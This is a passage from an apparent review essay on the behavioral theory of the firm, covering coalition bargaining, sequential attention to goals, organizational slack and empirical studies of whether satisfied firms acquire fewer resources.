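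Greve (2003) found a similar imbalance in a book that covers research spending, innovation, investment in assets and changes of market strategy, and draws on his own analysis of Japanese shipbuilders. Organizations that performed well reduced their rate of change quickly, while those that performed badly increased it only slowly. This is among the most favorable results for the idea of a self-limiting firm.

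Audia and Greve's study is one of the more direct tests of whether firms acquire less when they are satisfied, because it looks at factories. They followed eleven shipbuilders listed on the Tokyo and Osaka stock exchanges from 1974 to 1995, which gave them 178 yearly observations. The smallest firm, Naikai, had 538 employees, and the largest, Mitsubishi, had 78,104. Audia and Greve measured growth in the value of machinery, and also combined growth in machinery, other real assets and the number of workers into an index of expansion.

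Cyert and March's theory predicts that a firm will take more risks the further it falls below its aspiration. Measured by the index, however, shipbuilders as a whole expanded less as their shortfall grew. When Audia and Greve let the effect vary with firm size, they found this pattern among small firms, while the largest either expanded more or did not respond. They estimated that if return on equity was 5 points below target, the smallest firm would end the year with about 4 percent less machinery than if it had met its target, and the largest with about 14 percent more.

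They explain this with an idea from March and the decision researcher Zur Shapira, that managers sometimes focus on the aspiration level and sometimes on the survival point, the level of performance at which the firm fails. A large shipbuilder can lose money for years, so its managers see a bad result as a shortfall to make up. Managers of a small one see the same result as a step toward bankruptcy and avoid anything that could bring it closer. The difference remained after Audia and Greve accounted for the cash each firm generated, which suggests that a lack of cash doesn't explain it. They also found that expansion raised small firms' debts and the share of their cash that went on interest, but had no significant effect on either in large firms.

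Above the target, expansion generally fell as returns rose, as one would expect if satisfied firms acquire less. When return on equity was 10 points above target, the largest firm's score on the expansion index was slightly less than half a standard deviation lower, while the effect for the smallest firm was too weak to distinguish from chance. For machinery alone, by contrast, small firms clearly bought less as they did better. The sample had only eleven firms, few of them very large, so the estimates for any given size are shaky. The results also come from one country, in a period when employers honored guarantees of lifetime employment and could not easily shed workers.

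Iyer's Purdue University dissertation, *Performance feedback view of the timing of acquisitions, direction of diversification*, used records of American manufacturers from 1980 to 2000 to estimate how likely a firm was to buy another at any given time. Firms above their aspirations behaved differently from firms below them. In a 2008 article, Iyer and Miller reported that firms below their aspirations were more likely to buy another firm as their performance improved toward those aspirations, and that firms close to bankruptcy were less likely to buy.

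This agrees with what Audia and Greve found for small shipbuilders, but fits poorly with a simple reading of problemistic search. The companies with the greatest shortfall had the most reason to look for a solution, but were the least able to pay for this one or persuade a lender that it was wise.

### Do satisfied firms acquire less?

Hundreds of studies have tested how firms react to doing better or worse than they hoped, and several teams have pooled the results. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021), by Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler, covers 113 studies and describes their results as varied and sometimes conflicting. *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, by Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, pools 259 results from 154 studies. These results varied similarly, but the evidence that shortfalls lead firms to search was stronger than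 the evidence that shortfalls lead them to change.

The largest of these reviews, *Unfinished business* (2023), covers 205 studies with about 3.4 million firm-years. Firms responded more the further they fell below their aspirations. The correlation, 0.076, is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small and accounts for about 0.6 percent of the variation in what firms do. Above aspirations, the average correlation was indistinguishable from zero, so firms far above their targets were, on average, about as active as firms slightly above them.

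An average of zero could come from a mix of firms that relax with success and firms that grow bolder. The reviewers separated studies with positive correlations above the target (averaging 0.087) from those with negative ones (averaging −0.077), and both averages differed clearly from zero. But they sorted the studies by the sign of the result, so the two averages were bound to fall on opposite sides of zero.

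The peer comparisons collected by Blettner and colleagues are more informative because they sorted the studies by whom firms compared themselves with. Firms that had overtaken similar firms became less active the further ahead they were, with a correlation of −0.046. Firms that had overtaken the best in their industry became more active, with a correlation of 0.104. The second correlation is based on only three results and just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. If it holds up, success does not slow down the firms at the top, which already have the most resources.

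Some of this may depend on the people in charge. In *Unfinished business*, studies that took account of chief executives' bonuses, stock options and shareholdings found weaker responses above aspirations, both upward and downward, than studies that did not. The paper argues that an executive with a lot to lose is reluctant to gamble once the firm is doing well. This evidence comes from comparing studies, which differ in many other ways, and not from directly comparing firms with different pay. Still, it is a reason for caution about treating restraint as a property of the firm, because the same company might behave differently at the same level of profit under a different pay contract.

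The tests also depend on targets that researchers have had to guess. Most tests calculate a target from past results, from peers or from a mixture of the two, rather than asking managers what they were aiming for. They then check whether behavior changes around that target. *Comparison of Alternative Measures of Organizational Aspirations* criticizes studies for choosing among several such formulas without discussing what each assumes, and for mostly relying on a single measure of performance. Errors in the target would misclassify some satisfied firms as dissatisfied and vice versa, so the true effects may be somewhat larger than the pooled estimates.

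These studies suggest that success sometimes slows acquisition, most clearly in the shipyards, but that satisfied firms do not reliably acquire less. "Response" in the pooled studies also includes many actions besides acquisition, such as changing strategy or spending more on research, that a firm can take without getting bigger.

A firm can also grow without responding to anything. In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) studied airlines and trucking companies over ten years and also ran a laboratory study. The more successful a firm had been, the more it stuck to its existing strategy after a radical change in its environment, and its performance suffered as a result. Cyert and March's theory predicts that satisfied managers will stop looking for new things to do, but not that they will stop what they are already doing. If an airline has been adding routes every year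 and its managers are pleased with the results, they have no reason to search for another strategy and will probably go on adding routes.

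## How a coalition sets goals and attends to them in turn

The members of a coalition want different things, and the same year's results may please the sales manager and alarm the bank. Most research on targets nonetheless treats each firm as if it had one target and one person who cared about it. Cyert and March drew on Chester Barnard to explain why people with such different aims stay together. Barnard was a telephone company executive whose 1938 book *The Functions of the Executive* had also influenced Simon.

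### Why people take part

Barnard thought people take part in an organization as long as the inducements they get from it are worth more to them than what they contribute. A machinist contributes her working hours and gets a wage and the company of her colleagues. A customer contributes the price and gets the product. Suppose the machinist earns $50,000 a year, would pay $3,000 a year to keep her colleagues, and could earn $48,000 in a similar job among strangers. Her employer could cut her pay by almost $5,000 before she would leave.

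In Simon's account, an organization survives only if its members' contributions are enough to provide the inducements that keep them contributing. This condition sets a minimum on the resources an organization must acquire, because members leave if it can't provide those inducements, but it sets no maximum, because having more than it needs doesn't drive members away.

Barnard also thought that executives depend on the consent of the people they command. In good organizations, he wrote, "orders will not be issued that cannot or will not be obeyed". The economist Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, points out that his field spent decades assuming the opposite. In most of its models, the boss makes a decision and it is automatically carried out. If Barnard was right, a chief executive who wants to double the size of a company must first find out whether the people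 who would do the work will go along.

In "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" (1962), March described the executive as a "political broker" and denied that executives can end conflict by paying people and getting them to agree on one higher purpose. In the textbook theory, by contrast, the owner's goal becomes the firm's goal once the owner pays workers the going wage. In 1963, Cyert and March wrote, "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not."

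If firms literally had no goals, they couldn't show how agents with goals behave, which would undermine the comparison between firms and other goal-pursuing agents. But Cyert and March went on writing about organizational goals, by which they meant the demands that a coalition has currently agreed to meet. Firms do pursue goals in that sense, and the goals change when the agreement changes.

Gibbons, a former student of March's, writes that Simon mostly asked how an organization can be more rational than its members, while March mostly asked why it is often less rational. Better calculation would remove a limit on resource acquisition that comes from poor planning, but a limit that comes from disagreement among a firm's members could remain even if every member calculated perfectly.

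### Paying with policy

Cyert and March used "side payment" for anything given to a member of the coalition to secure participation, including money, personal treatment, authority and organizational policy. They thought that many side payments are commitments about policy, and that a coalition forms its goals mainly through such commitments. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to build up strategy and organizations rather than finance and accounting. The promise is a side payment to the dean's supporters, and it also sets the school's direction.

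Suppose the sales manager of the example firm wants to sell at least 45 units, while the owners prefer 40, the most profitable number. Selling 45 would reduce profit from 1,600 to 1,575. If a yearly bonus of 20 would persuade the sales manager to accept 40, the owners should pay it, since they would otherwise lose 25. The bonus changes who gets the money but not how much the firm produces. If the owners instead promise never to let output fall below 45, the firm spends 900 a year on production rather than 800 for as long as the promise lasts. The form of the payment therefore affects how many resources the firm uses.

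Owners might still choose the promise, because a sales manager may want a bigger department more than a bigger salary, and a bonus this year does not settle what happens next year. A contract covering every future decision would settle it, but nobody can write one. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in the Carnegie tradition, gives the lack of such contracts as one reason conflict inside firms persists. Gibbons adds that economists' usual tools for dividing a coalition's winnings assume a fixed prize that members can share out like cash, but in a firm the payments help determine the size of the prize.

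### What keeps a deal in place

Cyert and March thought that budgets and precedents keep a firm's goals from changing from week to week, even if members can always reopen the bargaining. A budget sets what a department may spend and commits the rest of the firm to allowing it. Anyone who reopens one department's budget invites the others to reopen theirs, so next year's talks usually start from this year's figures. People also treat past settlements as binding, which saves them from bargaining over the same issues again.

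Starbuck (1983) goes further in *Organizations as Action Generators*, arguing that organizations do most things without any current reason. An activity may begin to meet a need, but it becomes automatic once managers give it specialists, a budget and floor space. That is why reformers propose zero-based budgeting, which makes departments justify all their spending from scratch.

His main case is Facit, a Swedish maker of business machines whose top managers believed mechanical calculators were the heart of the company. In the mid-1960s Facit borrowed heavily to build new calculator plants. Between 1962 and 1970 its workforce grew by 70 percent, its sales and profits more than doubled, and managers at every level agreed about what a calculator factory should look like. Then customers switched to electronic calculators. The top managers tried to save the calculator factories by closing the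 ones that made typewriters and office furniture. When a larger firm bought Facit, its managers found that demand for typewriters was at least three times what the company could make, and demand for furniture at least twice.

Starbuck blames Facit's routines, through which managers learned a great deal about their own customers and nothing about people who were buying electronic machines. The closures also look like what a coalition built around calculators would choose. Either way, an old agreement kept the company expanding in one direction for years and then led it to shrink in the wrong place. Commitments of this kind prolong whatever the coalition last agreed to, whether that was growth or restraint.

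### Managing conflict without settling it

Conflict within a firm usually reaches only what Cyert and March called "quasi-resolution". Members keep their incompatible aims, and nobody converts those aims to a common measure, but the firm still gets its work done.

Firms divide their problems among departments. The sales department looks after sales, the factory looks after production, and each can act sensibly on its own problem without thinking about the whole firm. Cyert and March expected this division to lead departments to slant the information they pass on, and expected recipients to allow for the slant. A finance director who knows that sales forecasts always run high, for example, will mark them down.

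Firms also require only that each decision be acceptable on each goal. A sales manager who wanted to sell as much as possible could never agree with a factory manager who wanted to make as little as possible. But if the sales manager wants at least 45 units and the factory manager wants at most 55, any number from 45 to 55 satisfies both, and they may never discover that their preferences conflict.

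When demands clash, managers can deal with them at different times, which Cyert and March called sequential attention. They compared a firm under pressure both to keep production steady and to satisfy customers with a political organization that people pull left and right, and that goes first one way and then the other. Suppose the example firm's sales manager insists on at least 55 units and its factory manager on at most 45. The firm can make 55 one year, after complaints from sales, and 45 the next, after complaints from the factory. It earns 1,375 and then 1,575, an average of 1,475, where a steady 50 units would earn 1,500. Avoiding the argument therefore lowers profit by an average of 25 a year, plus the expense of changing output.

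Sequential attention can also be a response to scarce resources. *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals* (Hu, 2012), a dissertation on carmakers, quotes Toyota's manager for vehicle safety during the company's 2010 recall crisis. Toyota was moving engineers to safety and quality work, and he said this might slow the development of new models.

### Goals as constraints

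Simon's satisficing rule can handle this kind of conflict with a small change. In the 1955 paper, Simon pointed out that a decision may have several payoffs that nobody can add together. His first example was a group, where each member has a separate payoff. Another was a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige. If V₁, V₂ and so on are the payoffs, and k₁, k₂ and so on are the lowest levels that count as acceptable, an option is satisfactory when

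Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i

A group satisfices when each member gets at least what that member requires. Simon noted that he had called such an outcome a viable solution in his earlier work on the employment relation. The group can apply this rule without deciding how much one member's gain is worth in terms of another's loss.

A coalition that can't find an option that meets everyone's demands can, like any satisficer, lower its standards or search more widely. If it asks members to accept less, it may stay the same size, but if it looks for new products and markets that would satisfy everyone, it will probably grow.

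Simon's mathematical comparison was with the kind of planning problem that governments solve in wartime. A mobilization plan has to stay within the available workforce and steelmaking capacity. A planner can look for the best plan within those limits, or can treat a minimum output as another limit, just like the supply of steel, and accept any plan that meets them all.

In "On the Concept of Organizational Goal" (1964), Simon argued that an organization's actions usually have to meet a set of requirements, and that the whole set is best described as the organization's goal. People tend to call just one requirement the goal, often because it matters to them personally or because they start from it when looking for options. A company's "profit goal" may then be one constraint among many, and most employees may never think about it.

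If every requirement in the coalition's set is a minimum, none of them limits the firm's growth. A limit has to come from a member who becomes worse off as the firm grows.

### The example firm as a coalition

In the example firm, finance requires a profit of at least 1,200, so it accepts any output from 20 to 60 units. Sales insists on at least 45, because its staff would otherwise have too little to do. Production will not go above 55, because more would mean night shifts.

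| Output | Profit | Cost of production | Finance | Sales | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,600 | 800 | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| 45 | 1,575 | 900 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 50 | 1,500 | 1,000 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 55 | 1,375 | 1,100 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 60 | 1,200 | 1,200 | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

All three accept any output from 45 to 55, which is more than the 40 that maximizes profit. The coalition therefore spends between 12.5 and 37.5 percent more on production than a maximizing owner would. Its final output within the range again depends on its history. If the firm starts at 30 units, finance and production are content, but sales complains, and output rises five units at a time until it reaches 45. If it starts at 70, finance complains first, because profit is only 700. Output falls to 60, which satisfies finance but not production,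 and then to 55, which satisfies all three.

Finance has surprisingly little influence over the choice of output. It could raise its profit target from 1,200 to 1,375 without ruling out any of the agreed outputs. Even a target of 1,575, more than 98 percent of the highest possible profit, would leave the coalition at 45 units. Only a still higher target would bring finance and sales into open conflict. A department that cares about size can therefore get a good deal of it before the department that cares about profit raises an objection.

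Different demands would change the result. If sales were content with 25 units and production refused to make more than 35, the agreed range would be 25 to 35, all of it below 40, and the firm would spend less on production than a maximizer. So in this theory a coalition can be bigger or smaller than a maximizing firm, depending on which members want size and which dislike it.

### Does consent hold a firm back?

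Coalitions may restrain expansion because the highest output everyone accepts is the lowest of the members' upper limits, here production's limit of 55 units. A new member can lower that figure but not raise it. A lender who refuses to finance more than 50 units would lower it to 50, and a union that dislikes overtime might lower it further. The more people whose consent a firm needs, the more likely one of them will object to growth.

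Bargaining also takes up managers' time. Cyert and March had the impression that most managers spend much more time and energy on their own coalition than on the outside world, and those hours can't go into finding new markets. Hu cites the economist Edith Penrose's related argument from 1959 that planning for rapid growth draws managers' attention away from keeping production costs down.

Some evidence fits this reading. *Content and process* describes a 2020 study by Obloj and Sengul, who found that the more goals a firm pursued at once, the less likely it was to improve on any one of them. Extra goals hurt progress on market share, costs and exports, but not on revenue or profit margins. Firms with many goals therefore had trouble taking business from rivals, but apparently not with bringing in more money, which is closer to the question about resources.

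A new member can also raise the lowest output that everyone accepts, which is the highest of the members' lower limits. In the example, adding sales raised it from 20 to 45. Requiring everyone's consent narrows the range from both ends, so it restrains growth only if the members who prefer a smaller organization have firm demands and those who prefer a larger one do not.

### Does growth buy consent?

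On the other reading, firms grow because growth is the easiest way to keep a coalition together. Suppose the members of the example firm ask for a total of 1,500 in the first year, and each expects 5 percent more every year. The firm can earn at most 1,600 a year in its market, so it can pay the 1,575 they ask for in the second year but not the 1,654 they ask for in the third. From then on, any member's raise has to come out of someone else's share. If the firm enters a second, identical market, it can earn 3,200 a year and meet everybody's demands until the seventeenth year, when it needs a third market.

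Each member wants a slightly bigger payment, and the executive can meet all their demands by expanding the firm, so it grows even though nobody in this example wants it to be large. The growth has no set limit because members' demands keep rising, even though every member satisfices. If the demands stayed at 1,500, the firm would never have to leave its first market.

A coalition may also find it easier to agree on getting resources than on using them. The person who wants to restore a cathedral and the one who wants to open a casino could agree to raise money together long before they agreed on how to spend it. *Bringing Politics Back In* (Levinthal and Pham, 2024) quotes March, who later made a similar point about politics in general. He argued that the most natural coalition is one of people who all want the same policy, because each new member adds strength without requiring a compromise.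 Growth often comes close to such a policy, since it can bring jobs for workers, promotions for managers and orders for suppliers. Under instrumental convergence, each agent has a reason to want resources because they are useful for many different goals. That usefulness also gives agents with different goals a reason to seek resources together.

Cyert and March's own observations also suggest that firms tend to seek growth. They thought that five goals covered most decisions about prices and output in the firms they studied: production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Sales and market share are both about selling more. They also noticed that people with a pet project wait for a crisis that will justify it, and one of the two pet projects they mention, as Starbuck quotes them, is "expansion in our own department".

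A firm can also avoid choosing between two options by funding both. *Content and process* describes research by Joseph and Wilson on Motorola, where headquarters and a new division saw a new technology as an opportunity, while an older unit saw it as a threat. The new division and the older unit competed for the company's money and the same customers. The company separated them, and each continued with its own technology. A firm that could afford only one technology would have had to decide which unit was right.

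When a firm enters a second market to ease conflict among its members, it needs a second sales manager, more workers and perhaps a lender, who all join the coalition with demands of their own. If they want about as much as the new market earns, the firm will grow without reducing the conflict. *A Behavioral Resource-Based View of the Firm* (Pitelis, 2007) combines Cyert and March's ideas with Penrose's and argues that conflict inside a firm may affect how it uses its excess resources, and so how it grows. A firm can also ease conflict without growing if it has enough surplus resources to give everyone a little more.

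### Insurers that had met their profit goals

If managers attend to their goals in turn, those who have met their profit goal may move on to the next goal rather than relax. Greve (2008) tested this in *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, using data on general insurers, which cover risks such as fire and accidents. Earlier research on aspirations had concentrated on profit, but Greve proposed that managers also form an aspiration level for size by comparing their firm with others. A strict version of sequential attention, with profit first, then gives a prediction for each combination of profit and size results.

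| Profit goal | Size goal | What managers attend to | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Missed | Profit | Being small does not lead to growth |
| Missed | Met | Profit | Size gives no reason to grow |
| Met | Missed | Size | The firm expands |
| Met | Met | Neither | Size gives no reason to grow |

The insurers broadly behaved this way, growing more when they were below their aspiration level for size, especially if they had met their performance goals. Greve reports a difference of degree, so some insurers may have pursued size before their profits were satisfactory, which the strict version rules out.

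This result complicates the idea that satisficing halts acquisition, because satisfactory profit made small insurers more likely to act on their wish to be bigger. The Japanese shipbuilders that Audia and Greve studied tended to expand less as their returns rose above target, but that comparison measured satisfaction by profit alone. A shipyard satisfied with both its profit and its size would have had no reason to grow, while one satisfied only with its profit might have behaved like the insurers.

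The insurers' wish to grow came from comparison, so it had a limit. A firm already as big as its managers thought it should be had no such reason to expand. But the limit depends on the size of other firms. If four insurers have sizes of 60, 80, 100 and 160, and those below the average grow to reach it, the average rises from 100 to 115 and they have to grow again. They stop only as they approach 160, by which time the four together are 60 percent bigger. This assumes enough new customers for all of them. Otherwise, one insurer's growth shrinks another, and some insurer is always below average.

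Part of the explanation may be who controls the firm when it is doing well. *Content and process* reports a 2016 study by Desai, who found that boards of directors get more involved in decisions when performance is poor, and that managers then have to compromise. In ordinary times, managers can mostly follow their own priorities. If managers like running bigger firms and boards care mainly about profit, the main obstacle to growth disappears when the board is satisfied. Desai did not study growth, so this connection is a guess, but it would explain why the need for consent might restrain a firm least when it can best afford to expand.

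Insurers may also put profit first because growth is dangerous for them. An insurer can win customers quickly by charging less or accepting worse risks, but the claims arrive later. Eling, Jia and Schaper studied the growth, profitability and safety of insurers and found that those that first put profitability ahead of growth were more likely to end up with both. Attending to profit first may have delayed these firms' growth rather than limited it.

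### When there are more than two goals

The theory of sequential attention is easy to apply to Greve's study because it had two goals, and managers who have met one can only turn to the other. According to Hu, it was the only empirical study of two organizational goals up to 2012, and none had looked at more. With three goals, the theory does not determine which one comes next. Hu followed the fuel efficiency, safety and reliability of cars on the American market from 1980 to 2009. Shifts in attention depended on how the goals were related and on the context, and Hu concluded that the theory needs substantial changes.

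Airlines depart from the theory in another way. *Content and process* reports that Gaba and Greve (2019) found airlines responded more strongly to poor safety when their profits were low. An airline that attended to profit first would put safety off while it was losing money, because replacing aircraft models that have poor safety records costs money, at least in the short run. Gaba and Greve attribute the finding to managers' fear that a struggling airline would not survive a crash. Fear of failure had a similar effect on the small shipbuilders, which cut back when they fell short of their targets.

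Profit also seems to have a broader role than a goal that firms attend to in turn. Greve's later review, *Structuring the situation*, describes profitability as a kind of "master switch" for the whole organization. When it falls below the aspiration level, firms change many things at once, from research spending to alliances. The review finds very substantial evidence for this, but few studies have looked at how firms respond to several goals. There is therefore much less evidence for sequential attention itself than for firms reacting to poor profits.

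*Content and process* notes that research on sequential attention mostly assumes a firm's goals have a stable, uncontested order of priority. But that order determines whose problems the firm deals with first, so if March was right about coalitions, their members would fight over it.

### Models of coalition politics

Levinthal and Pham built a computer model in which members fight over how the firm measures success. The firm has three divisions, each serving its own market, and headquarters must choose between two performance measures, such as profit and sales growth. Measuring growth favors divisions in young markets, while measuring profit favors those in mature ones. Headquarters also makes a choice that affects all the divisions, such as which core technology to invest in. The divisions keep adjusting their own policies to suit headquarters' choices.

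A number between 0 and 1 sets the degree of conflict. At 0, which measure is used makes no systematic difference to how well any division appears to do. At 0.5, a division's payoffs range from 0.25 to 1 under the measure that favors it and from 0 to 0.75 under the other. At 1, its worst payoff under the favorable measure is at least as good as its best under the unfavorable one.

The political version of the model gives each division influence in proportion to its share of the firm's performance, and the measure changes only if the weighted preferences favor a change. Levinthal and Pham compare it with a version in which a well-meaning leader picks whatever seems best for the whole firm. When markets are stable, the leader does better. In the political firm, divisions favored by the current measure look more successful, which gives them more influence, and they use it to keep that measure.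 With high conflict, one favored division may carry more weight than the other two together. The firm starts with a randomly chosen measure, and when conflict is above 0.5, it still has that measure at the end about 85 percent of the time.

This suggests that how many resources a firm seeks may be partly an accident of its early history, which can influence whether it pursues growth or profit. A company that first judged its divisions by sales growth would promote people who are good at increasing sales, and they would defend the measure that got them promoted.

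In the model, politics can also speed up change. Levinthal and Pham let one market grow steadily until it made up more than 90 percent of the total. At low to moderate levels of conflict, the political firm switched strategy about 35 to 47 periods earlier than the firm with the well-meaning leader. Because the divisions had all adapted to the old strategy, switching seemed to hurt them on average, so the leader kept waiting. The political firm needed only a shift in power, and it switched when the divisions that wanted a change had about 60 to 65 percent of the market. The leader waited until they had more than 75 percent, though the best time to switch was at 50 percent. At high levels of conflict, the ruling divisions were so entrenched that the firm with the well-meaning leader did better again.

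Disagreement among members does not reliably make a firm slow to take opportunities. A division with a growing market can seize control and direct the firm toward that market sooner than a careful leader would. Coalitions can also influence expansion directly. *Content and process* reports Greve and Zhang's (2017) finding that, in Chinese companies during the country's economic transition, supporters of state socialism and supporters of market capitalism formed rival coalitions that affected mergers and acquisitions. In Levinthal and Pham's model, by contrast, market sizes are set outside the firm, so politics affects only how well the firm serves the markets it already has.

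## Organizational slack and where the surplus goes

Cyert and March called the surplus that can ease a coalition's conflicts "organizational slack". It consists of the resources an organization has beyond the payments it must make to keep its coalition together. A textbook firm in equilibrium has no slack, because its workers, suppliers and lenders get just enough to stay and the owners get the rest. In Cyert and March's firm, every group can get part of the surplus. Shareholders receive larger dividends than it would take to keep them from selling, workers earn more than they would accept, departments hire people they don't need, and customers pay less than they would be willing to pay.

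A satisfied firm stays the same size if it spends its surplus on comfort, but it grows if it spends the surplus on factories, even if it has never missed a target.

### Slack in good and bad years

Suppose the example firm earns 1,500 by making 50 units. The owners would keep their money in the firm for 1,200, so its slack is 300. The firm might spend the 300 on extra dividends (120), wages above the going rate (80), an assistant for the sales manager (60) and free deliveries to old customers (40), though nobody would leave if these payments stopped.

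The next table shows what happens if demand weakens for two years while the firm keeps making 50 units.

| Year | Price | Revenue | Left after production costs | Owners need | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Second | 45 | 2,250 | 1,250 | 1,200 | 50 |
| Third | 40 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | −200 |

In the second year the firm loses 250. It absorbs the loss by dropping the extra dividend, leaving the assistant's post empty and charging customers for delivery, so the coalition has nothing to renegotiate. In the third year the slack runs out. The owners could still get 1,200 if the firm cut output to 40, but the sales department in the earlier example refuses to sell fewer than 45, and at 45 the firm earns only 1,125. No output now satisfies both the owners and the sales department, so they start the argument that slack had postponed.

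Slack is hard to measure because some of it looks like ordinary cost. If workers and suppliers would have settled for 18 per unit instead of 20, another 100 of surplus is hidden in the cost of production. Researchers therefore have to use rougher measures. In a review of this research, *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*, Suzuki (2013) separates absorbed slack, such as excess inventory, spare machines and extra office staff, from unabsorbed slack, such as cash and securities. Managers can spend unabsorbed slack on almost anything, but to use absorbed slack they usually have to sell something or move or dismiss someone first.

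### Why good times leave a surplus

Slack builds up when a firm's income rises faster than its members' demands, even if nobody plans it. Demands can lag because members base them partly on what they received before, and most members don't know how well the firm is doing.

Cyert and March thought slack stabilizes a firm in two ways. In bad times it is an emergency fund, as in the example firm's second year. In good times it absorbs income that would otherwise raise people's aspirations. Suppose the owners set each year's requirement halfway between their last requirement and the last reported profit. If the firm reports the full 1,500, they will want 1,350 the next year. If managers first spend 250 on extra staff and wages and report 1,250, the owners will want only 1,225. When the weaker year comes and the firm can earn no more than 1,250, it will fall 100 short of a 1,350 requirement but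 can meet one of 1,225 by cutting nearly all the extras.

A firm with plenty of slack should therefore miss its targets less often and by smaller margins, and Suzuki infers that it will search less for solutions to problems.

The stabilizing effect depends on members not getting used to the extra payments. If the workers and the sales manager come to expect last year's extra payments, the amount needed to hold the coalition together rises from 1,200 to 1,500 and the slack disappears, although the firm is spending the same as before. If employees and customers adjusted as quickly as the managers of the Japanese shipbuilders seem to have done, a firm would need rising income to have any slack.

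### Projects that no shortfall calls for

Suppose engineers at the example firm have long wanted 150 to develop a new product. They can probably get it in the year with 300 of slack, but not in the year with 50. Cyert and March argued that slack pays for innovations that have strong support in some part of the organization but would not be approved when money is scarce. Researchers now call this slack search, to distinguish it from the search that follows a missed target. A department can propose a project because it finds the work interesting, and the rest of the coalition can agree because the project doesn't use money they were counting on.

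Slack search counts against the claim that satisficing stops firms from acquiring resources. If the engineers' product opens a second market, the firm grows because it was doing well, without ever having had a problem to solve. But nobody chose the project for its return, so much of the money may go to things that bring in no resources.

Suzuki expects slack to reduce improvements to existing products, because comfortable managers feel little urgency about current problems, and to increase exploration outside the current business, which takes years to pay off and is easy to cancel in a crisis. Suzuki offers this as an untested way to reconcile conflicting findings about slack and innovation.

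The best-known attempt to reconcile them is a 1996 study by the management scholars Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati, who surveyed 264 departments in two multinational companies. They estimated slack by asking managers how much output would fall if their department lost a tenth of its staff time or budget. Innovation was highest in departments with a moderate amount of slack. With too little, departments lacked the resources to experiment, and with too much, discipline weakened and people pursued projects of doubtful value. If growth followed the same curve, slack would encourage it only up to a point. But Suzuki also cites research that found the opposite curve for risk-taking, and sees no clear reason to expect one over the other.

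Studies of slack and profit are mixed too. *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments* (Bradley, 2010) describes one group of researchers who think slack lets managers tolerate bad strategies and another who think it allows cooperation and experiments and protects firms from shocks. A curved relationship between slack and performance has partly reconciled their results. A meta-analysis of 66 studies by Daniel, Lohrke and colleagues (2004) found that firms with more slack generally perform better, but this may be because profitable firms have more left over.

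### The quiet life

The economist John Hicks suggested in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". A manager whose job is safe may prefer avoiding trouble to maximizing the firm's profit or size. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, tested this on American manufacturers.

Well-supervised and badly supervised companies differ in many ways besides supervision, so comparing them would not settle the question. Bertrand and Mullainathan instead used the "business combination" laws that thirty states passed between 1985 and 1991. Under these laws, anyone who bought a large stake in a company without its board's approval had to wait three to five years before merging with it or selling its assets. Raiders often paid for takeovers by selling parts of the target, so the laws made hostile takeovers much harder to finance.

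A state's law covers the firms incorporated there, wherever their factories are. Two factories in New York face the same local economy, but if one belongs to a Delaware company and the other to a California company, only the first gained protection when Delaware passed its law in 1988. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared changes in factories like these, using about 224,000 yearly records from 1976 to 1995.

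| Outcome | Typical level | Estimated change after a law |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | $7.60 an hour | Up 1.3 percent |
| Wages in head offices and similar units | – | Up about 4 percent |
| Chance that a firm closes or sells a plant in a given year | 9 percent | Down 2.5 points |
| Chance that a plant is newly built or bought in a given year | 6.5 percent | Down 1.9 points |
| Return on capital | 21 percent | Down 0.8 points |
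| Firm size | 12 plants | No clear change |

Managers who felt safer seem to have let employees have some of the surplus, perhaps to avoid conflict. They avoided closing old plants, which means layoffs and fights with unions, and opening new ones, which also takes effort. Productivity also fell, with the largest decline two or more years after a law passed.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's findings are the most direct evidence that firms consume their surplus. They aren't evidence of satisficing in Simon's sense, though, because the study did not examine whether the firms had met any target. The restraint it found comes from managers disliking difficult work, and managers who enjoyed such work might have used the same freedom to expand. The estimates for firm size are also too imprecise to rule out growth of a few percent.

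The one exception was employment in head offices and similar units, which rose by about a tenth. Bertrand and Mullainathan call this the only active empire building in their data.

### Did the takeover laws change anything?

The quiet-life result holds only if the laws made managers safer than before. Karpoff and Wittry (2013), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, argue that this is wrong for many firms and years, because thirty-eight states had an earlier generation of very strict takeover laws until the Supreme Court effectively struck them down in 1982. Massachusetts firms, for example, had strong protection from 1976 to 1982, little for some years after that, and then a business combination law in 1989. A study that treats all the years before 1989 as unprotected misclassifies nearly half of them, and could mistake the effect of losing protection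 for the effect of gaining it.

Some firms also asked for business combination laws. After Mesa Petroleum announced in July 1987 that it planned to buy a stake in Boeing, Washington's legislature met in a special session and passed one within two weeks. The law was therefore a response to Boeing's own situation, not an outside event.

Karpoff and Wittry reran tests of seven outcomes from earlier research, such as return on assets and capital spending, accounting for the other laws, court decisions and lobbying by firms. The effect of business combination laws was no longer statistically significant for four of the outcomes. Return on assets was still lower under several other kinds of takeover law, which gives some support to the idea that protected managers run less profitable firms. They did not retest wages or the opening and closing of plants.

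One of Bertrand and Mullainathan's checks helps address the problem of the earlier laws. When they used only the years from 1987, well after the Supreme Court decision, closures still fell by 1.7 points and openings by 1.4. But firms were more likely than usual to open or buy plants in the year before a law passed. They may have brought some expansion forward, which would exaggerate the later drop in openings.

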